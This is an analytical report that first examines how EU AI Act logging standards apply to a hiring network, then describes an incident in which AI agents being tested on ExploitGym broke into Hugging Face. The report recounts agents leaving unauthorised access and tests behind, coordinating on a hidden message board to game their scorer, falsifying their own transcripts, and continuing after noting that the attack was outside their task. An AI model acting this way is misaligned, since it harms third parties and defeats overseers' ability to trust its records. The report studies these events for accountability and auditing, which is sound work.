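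Civil society groups warned that the postponement could seriously weaken AI governance, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*. Their concern seems justified for the simpler duties. An employer doesn't need a European standard to keep its logs for six months or to tell applicants that software is ranking them. Lawmakers could have let those duties start on time and postponed only the ones that depend on technical detail.

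The exemption for older systems may matter more in the long run than the sixteen-month delay. If the Dublin firm sells one copy of its network before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives the firm a reason to launch early and then leave a flawed design alone. It is also unclear when retraining a network on new data would count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities, such as a network that screens applicants for a city council, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

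### What the draft logging standard means by traceability

The Act calls for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a system but does not define traceability. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1 (*AI trustworthiness framework*), defines it in general as the ability to trace a system and its history, from specification to retirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out for comment in May 2026. A note in the draft gives traceability a narrower meaning for Article 12. Logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of how the system functioned to verify that it ran "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and stayed within its intended purpose.

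In Marta's case, the log might record the time, the type of vacancy, her score of 41 and a hash of the network's weights, which identifies the exact version. An inspector could compare the hash with the one in the firm's technical documentation, and the vacancy with the uses the firm had declared. If both matched, the log would have done what the definition requires, but the inspector would still not know why Marta scored 41. If the network had penalised career breaks since its first sale, these checks would still show that it was working as approved.

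This kind of proof is still useful because it could reveal that the firm had updated the network without telling anyone, or that the chain was deciding which employees to dismiss with software designed to rank applicants. In either case, the original tests would be weak evidence of how the network now behaves. The proof relies on the log, so the firm would also need to show that nobody had altered it, for example with a chain of hashes.

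A better log could also help someone find the reason for a score. If the firm kept Marta's application and the old weights, as well as her score and the version number, an investigator could run the network again without the four-year gap. A rise in her score from 41 to 85, enough to put her in the top 40, would show that the gap had made the difference. The definition of traceability doesn't require this experiment, and it mentions only authorities and providers as the people who should be able to check the system, so an applicant or an employer would depend on one of them.

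### How the kind of harm affects the records

CEN-CENELEC would have the provider decide how much traceability its system needs. A table of "traceability levels" links characteristics of the hazardous situations the provider has identified to additional requirements. The first question in the table is whether any of the associated harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months.

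The draft defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights as well as injury, even if the victim is unaware of it, so Marta's rejection counts. It is less clear whether a discriminatory rejection is irreversible. The chain could compensate Marta or offer her another post, but it has given the original job to someone else. A provider that wants to delete its logs early might argue that money can repair the harm.

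Even a provider that accepts the longer period has to guess how long it will take to discover the harm. If Marta never learns why she was rejected, "until the harm can be identified" could mean keeping the logs forever. A practical solution would be to keep them at least until the time limit for discrimination claims has passed, and longer if a complaint or investigation has begun.

### Which events to log

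The draft defines an event as a change in the state of the system or its circumstances, or an expected change that fails to happen. For example, if recruiters go three months without overruling the network, that may be worth recording, because they may have stopped checking its advice. The draft groups events by purpose, and the examples below show what each group could include for the hiring network.

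| Purpose of the records | Possible event |
|---|---|
| Analysing situations that may show the system presents a risk | The proportion of women in the top 40 falls sharply |
| Analysing other hazardous situations | The software can't read some applications and gives them a score of 0 |
| Identifying possible substantial modifications | The hash of the weights changes |
| Monitoring after sale | The network's scores agree less often with the recruiters' own ratings |
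| Helping the deployer monitor the system | A recruiter overrules the ranking |

The log won't include the proportion of women unless someone has decided to calculate it. The firm therefore has to think of a possible harm before it can record the signs. The draft has a clause on reassessing which events to log as the system runs. This should help with harms that nobody foresaw, but it can't recover data that the firm failed to record earlier.

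The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 gives more engineering detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the standard, divides the triggers for a log entry into three groups: normal operation, such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request; automatic monitoring that detects an attack, unwanted bias or drift; and human oversight. An entry for an error should include the error's severity, the context and any attempts at recovery, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association. The format is flexible, and a company can build the recorder in hardware or software.

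*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as the technical basis and the European one, prEN 18229-1, as its connection to the Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was open for comment. That consultation ended on 20 August, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (Danish Standards, 2026), after which the drafters had to address the comments. CEN's catalogue schedules European publication of both texts for mid-2027, so companies may have only about six months to apply the final wording before the duties start.

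The standard will remain voluntary, but once the Commission accepts the final version and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that systems that comply with it meet the requirements it covers. Most companies could therefore end up using a narrow definition of traceability.

### Who checks the firm's own assessment

The Dublin firm chooses its test thresholds, sets the level of traceability and then certifies that its system complies. This gives it an incentive to set easy tests. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones ever need an outside assessor.

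Under self-assessment, the firm still has to put its claims in writing, and authorities can demand its documents and logs later. The firm risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. The Commission's AI Office has powers over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, including most stand-alone hiring systems of this kind. It can enter premises, copy records, order companies to keep data and impose daily penalties until they cooperate.

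These powers deter companies only if officials use them, and many countries were late to name an authority. The 2026 changes also made access less direct for bodies that protect fundamental rights. An equality body investigating Marta's rejection must now ask the market surveillance authority for documents the firm holds under the Act, and that authority must obtain them if necessary. The equality body keeps any separate powers it has under other laws. The extra step may avoid duplicate requests, but an overworked authority could delay the investigation until the firm has deleted the logs.

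An outside assessor paid by the firm may be lenient, and a single inspection before sale would miss later drift. Authorities could improve oversight at lower cost by inspecting a random sample of hiring systems each year and recalculating a few scores from the logs. The possibility of inspection would give firms a reason to keep usable records.

### Privacy and cost

A log detailed enough to explain Marta's score would contain her work history and perhaps information about her health or family. Thousands of such files would attract hackers, and an employer could use them for purposes the applicants never expected.

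Companies can reduce this risk without destroying the evidence. The firm could replace names with codes, keep the key separately and record each time someone opens a file. Once the time for claims has passed, it could delete individual applications and keep only totals by group, which would still show whether women had scored lower. Under ISO/IEC 24970, as VDE describes it, outsiders may see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and deletion once the logs are no longer needed. But keeping enough data to rerun Marta's application means keeping sensitive data about her, so somebody has to decide how long her ability to challenge the decision justifies the risk.

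Storage costs depend heavily on the system. If the hiring network handles 2,000 applications a day and each log entry is 100 kilobytes, six months of logs come to about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. A system that saves ten 300-kilobyte camera images a second would produce about 47 terabytes in the same period. ISO/IEC concedes that logging adds complexity and expense, and that it can slow a system down. For hiring software, the larger expense will probably be paying people to design the logs, answer requests and investigate problems. The Act lets smaller companies simplify some of their paperwork, although a faulty network can harm an applicant just as much when a small firm runs it.

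### Logs that nobody reads

Uber's managers rarely looked at the footage of their test drivers, and logs of hiring decisions could easily go unread too. ISO/IEC acknowledges that logs are useful only if an organisation has the tools, skills and procedures to interpret and act on them. In the introduction to its draft, it also warns that people often can't tell what is worth logging until a system is in use, and that what is worth logging can change over time.

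Experience in hospitals suggests that checks will be patchy. In the survey by Paige Nong and colleagues, fewer than half of the American hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for bias, although their medical staff had an interest in whether the models worked. Supermarket recruiters have less reason than hospital staff to run such checks, because they never meet the good applicants who were missed.

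The Act requires providers to actively analyse data and deployers to monitor their systems. But it sets no general minimum for how often they do this, how many cases they examine or what result should make them act. The Commission could have settled some of this in a binding template for monitoring plans, but in 2026 the European Parliament and Council removed its power to issue one so that providers could adapt their plans to their own organisations. Flexibility is reasonable for systems as different as hiring software and medical devices, but it also lets a firm write a plan that commits it to very little.

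A useful plan for the Dublin firm could fit on one page. Each month, a named employee would combine the totals from all customers and compare the results for men and women. If there was a gap so large that chance would produce it less than once in a hundred times, the firm would have two weeks to investigate and would tell its customers what it found. With monthly checks, it should expect a false alarm about once every eight years. Customers could see from the plan whether the firm had promised to look for the kind of bias that affected Marta, and an inspector could check whether it had looked.

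## OpenAI's agents in July 2026: explaining behaviour from records

In July 2026 OpenAI also had detailed records that nobody read in time. Several hundred of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took a week to realise that they were responsible. An agent is a language model that works on a task for hours or days, running commands and using tools without a person approving each step. These agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could read their stated reasons for acting, which the logs of Uber's car and the Dublin firm's hiring network don't provide.

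### The records and how investigators read them

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another.

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. The main outside account appeared on the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. They had:

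- a copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files;
- about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and its full written reasoning;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. They also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock.

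Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading eight hours a day would need more than twenty years to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, and then read selected extracts themselves.

This saved time, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out. It did find ordinary mistakes, such as a chart that left out much of the data. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code, and the model's summary didn't make clear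 that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change.

### Why the selection of transcripts mattered

On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They tried to trace fifteen messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, but found only three of those agents in the set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

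For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the investigators drew 100 messages at random. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages traceable to at least a likely author could be between about 94.5 and almost 100 per cent, so METR's estimate of "well over 95%" is plausible but slightly stronger than this sample alone can support. Parts of many transcripts were missing, leaving a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

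The wider set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had stopped at the first selection, the published account would have left this out, and readers could not have detected the omission.

### Numbers and coordination

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. The count of 700 depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications and could be somewhat off. The scale is still hard to doubt, because the board and the transcripts are separate records that largely agree.

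The records also show that the agents divided up the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of thirty randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though the experiments would probably make them fail their own tasks. Even these records have gaps, and METR doesn't know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

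### What the agents were trying to do

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The model labelled 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer (the program that would mark their work) or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. If these labels are right, at least 86 agents (97 + 89 − 100) gave both of the first two reasons. Asked to choose one main motive for each agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

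The other accounts emphasise the agents' search for solutions. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Hugging Face also described the break-in as an attempt to get answers to a test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that mainly try to manipulate the marking.

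The written reasoning also revealed that the agents were mistaken about how they would be scored. They had concluded from a research paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by a forbidden route, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents had already found a way to work out the expected answers, and could have got full marks by submitting them. Without the reasoning, it would be very hard to explain why they spent days on further cheating.

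Some evidence about motive doesn't depend on what the agents wrote. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times

This fits the explanation that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But agents with hard tasks also worked longer, which gave them more time to find the board and may explain part of the gap.

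Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but carried on. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain entries that misstate what an agent did or what the computer returned. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. But the search missed at least one known case, and a more thorough falsification might leave no trace. A chain of hashes reveals later changes to a log, but these entries were false from the start, so the recorder would have to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

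OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs are different from the transcripts OpenAI handed over, or OpenAI meant only the earlier training runs it was discussing.

### Warnings and the response

OpenAI's report covers a longer period than METR's and includes several early signs of trouble.

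| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
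| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the break-in |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July. The company confirmed its agents' connection to the breach partly by comparing findings with Hugging Face, which had found the same stolen credentials. If Hugging Face hadn't detected the intrusion itself, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn whom its agents had attacked.

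OpenAI then blocked the ExploitGym tests, withdrew the unreleased model and tightened the isolation of its test machines. Its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on staff using models to write code, and OpenAI expanded it to cover training and testing. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. This rule addresses the decision of 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

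OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company improved its methods after studying the incident. A fairer test would use incidents the designers hadn't seen and report how many false alarms staff had to handle.

### Limits on the outside investigation

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI had requested the other. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, could remove any non-public information, and limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty extracts. METR says that, apart from removals it notes, OpenAI took out nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some editing decisions.

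Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside review was narrow compared with the company's own. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, called the review's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted a neutral body with access and independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board. METR itself wants later investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that this could take months.

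### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state calls the agents' attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. It also alleges that the company refused to give the attorney general detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

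Xinhua reports that the state is seeking court orders, repayment of improper gains and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total $400,000, and court orders could affect OpenAI far more than that.

The early warnings in OpenAI's report help the state's argument that the company could have foreseen the attack. Other companies may decide to publish less as a result. A legal duty to report such incidents would weaken the incentive to withhold information, because companies would be penalised for not reporting.

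### Why written reasoning is tempting evidence

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out its working in ordinary language, called a chain of thought. The model produces each new word partly from the words it has already written, so this text serves as working memory on a long task. An agent that follows a plan for two days usually has to write the plan down, so an investigator has good reason to read its chain of thought.

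But companies train these models largely on whether the final result is right. That training doesn't ensure that the text mentions everything that affected the answer, and a lot of calculation happens inside the network without appearing in the text.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to A, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The six kinds of hint included answers hidden in the question's metadata and answers described as improperly obtained. When models switched to the hinted answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint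 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

Suppose a hint changes 20 of 100 answers, and the model mentions it in five of those 20 cases and in no others. An investigator who sees the hint in the reasoning can be confident that it mattered. In the remaining 95 cases the reasoning is silent, but the hint still changed 15 of the answers:

15 / 95 ≈ 16%

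Before reading anything, the investigator would have put the chance at 20 per cent. Silence has barely lowered it.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded models for choosing those answers. The models learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most of the tests they mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases. This is worrying for the OpenAI case because OpenAI's agents had also received rewards for cheating during training.

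### Newer results on whether reasoning is reliable

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on twelve models whose weights are public. Individual models acknowledged an influential hint in between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of cases, so Anthropic's low figures don't apply to every model. These rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Using a keyword search, Young also found that models acknowledged hints in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time but in their final answers only 28.6 per cent of the time, so someone who sees only the answer misses most of these acknowledgements.

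Planted hints are somewhat artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems without them. For instance, a model could give the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justify each answer with different reasoning. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not perfect.

A hint on a short question is also easier to leave unmentioned than a plan that takes days and involves hundreds of other agents. The experiments therefore don't undermine METR's finding that many agents wanted to understand the scorer, since the agents wrote this repeatedly and acted on it. They do weaken the finding that agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, because, as in the hint test, an agent may have a motive it doesn't write down.

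Whoever reads the records can also misjudge them. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models look for security flaws in code, then asked a jury of three other models to judge the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It judged one model's analyses correctly 42 per cent of the time, less than the 53 per cent it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Across three models, it identified only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. The jurors were somewhat older models than GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may have been worse readers, but METR's investigators had similar trouble checking a plausible-sounding technical story.

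*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) treats monitoring as depending on both what a model exposes and who reads it. It cites work in which the value of seeing a model's reasoning varied substantially with the reader's strength. A company that says it monitors reasoning should therefore also say which model reads it and how often that model is right.

### What looking inside adds

Researchers can also examine a model's calculations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another computed that the sum must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

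When someone asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That explanation is correct arithmetic and leads to the right answer, so no amount of checking the text would have exposed the mismatch. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from human writing, and learned to do it by a separate route. Nothing suggests that it was trying to deceive anyone. (It gave this explanation after answering, so the example says less about reasoning that a model writes and uses along the way.)

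The researchers tested their account by altering internal features and checking that the output changed as they expected. This is a considerable advantage over reading a transcript, but the method is slow. Anthropic reported that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even short prompts took hours of human work, so nobody could apply it to 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each. The method also relies on a simplified copy of the network, which can miss parts of the original calculation.

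Internal evidence can also be inconclusive. Li and colleagues found a pattern of activity linked to a model's statement that it had spotted a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This suggests the pattern affects the answer but is far from a full explanation of it. In a second study, they planted hints from supposed authorities, and seven methods failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the resulting changes. The cause may be spread across the network, or the methods may not be good enough yet.

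### An audit with a known answer

In a real incident, nobody can check whether the investigators found the true motive. Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by planting a motive themselves. They trained a model on invented documents claiming that reward models, the automatic graders used in training, had odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy most of these preferences. The model also satisfied others it had only read about, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the graders. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

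Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it. The successful teams found the invented documents by searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into many patterns, some of which people can label.

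This is good evidence that access helps, though one unsuccessful team is too few to show how much of the difference came from access rather than skill or luck. The task was also easier than a real investigation, because the auditors knew there was something to find and the training data contained documents that almost revealed it. There may be no such documents for a motive that develops gradually from millions of rewarded actions.

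Results from a 2026 benchmark, *AuditBench*, are less favourable to internal tools. An AI agent audits 56 models, each with one of fourteen planted behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. The agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied questions. Some tools produced useful clues when researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent reach the right conclusion, so more access helps only if the auditor can interpret what it reveals.

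OpenAI's review of its own training comes closer to investigating causes. OpenAI examined the written reasoning from earlier runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common as training went on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. This makes it plausible that training taught the models to look for such shortcuts. METR didn't check this part, and the review relied on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed cheating that didn't appear there.

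### The access an auditor needs

Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a model's reasoning: its internal activity, the full written reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation shown to users. A summary can omit signs of doubt or changes of mind, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight state which level they examined, and which steps of their argument they tested and which they assumed. The table adds training records and new experiments, which were useful in the other cases.

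| Access | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | Visible behaviour | The fourth team in the hidden-objective audit, which failed |
| Full reasoning and actions | The order of events and the reasons the model wrote | METR's investigation |
| Training data and past training runs | Where a behaviour may have come from | The three successful audit teams; OpenAI's review |
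| Weights and internal activity | Whether a stated step affects the output | The addition study |
| The original set-up, to run again with changes | What makes the behaviour more or less likely | OpenAI's later tests |

The required level depends on the question. An insurer settling a claim from Hugging Face might need only the transcripts, while a regulator deciding whether OpenAI may restart the model would also need the last three levels. The credit agency in the Austrian phone contract case faced a much simpler problem, because its formula was short enough for an expert to check.

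### Predicting what the agents would do next

The July records are enough to reconstruct the events in detail and identify a probable motive. They are a much weaker basis for predicting the agents' behaviour, because they cover one unusual setting, with many impossible tasks and some safeguards switched off. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. The investigators also didn't have the main model, so they couldn't have tested this.

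OpenAI ran new tests and found that the instructions and software around its public products could cut a model's tendency to break into off-limits systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. These tests are more useful for prediction than rereading the transcripts, because the company changed the conditions and measured the effect. But if half of 20,000 agents would otherwise break in, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 that did.

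Using an average rate also assumes that the agents act independently, which they didn't in July. The main message board began with one agent asking for help, and within six hours 76 agents were posting on it. Testing each agent alone could show a very low rate of misconduct and still miss what happens when the agents can communicate.
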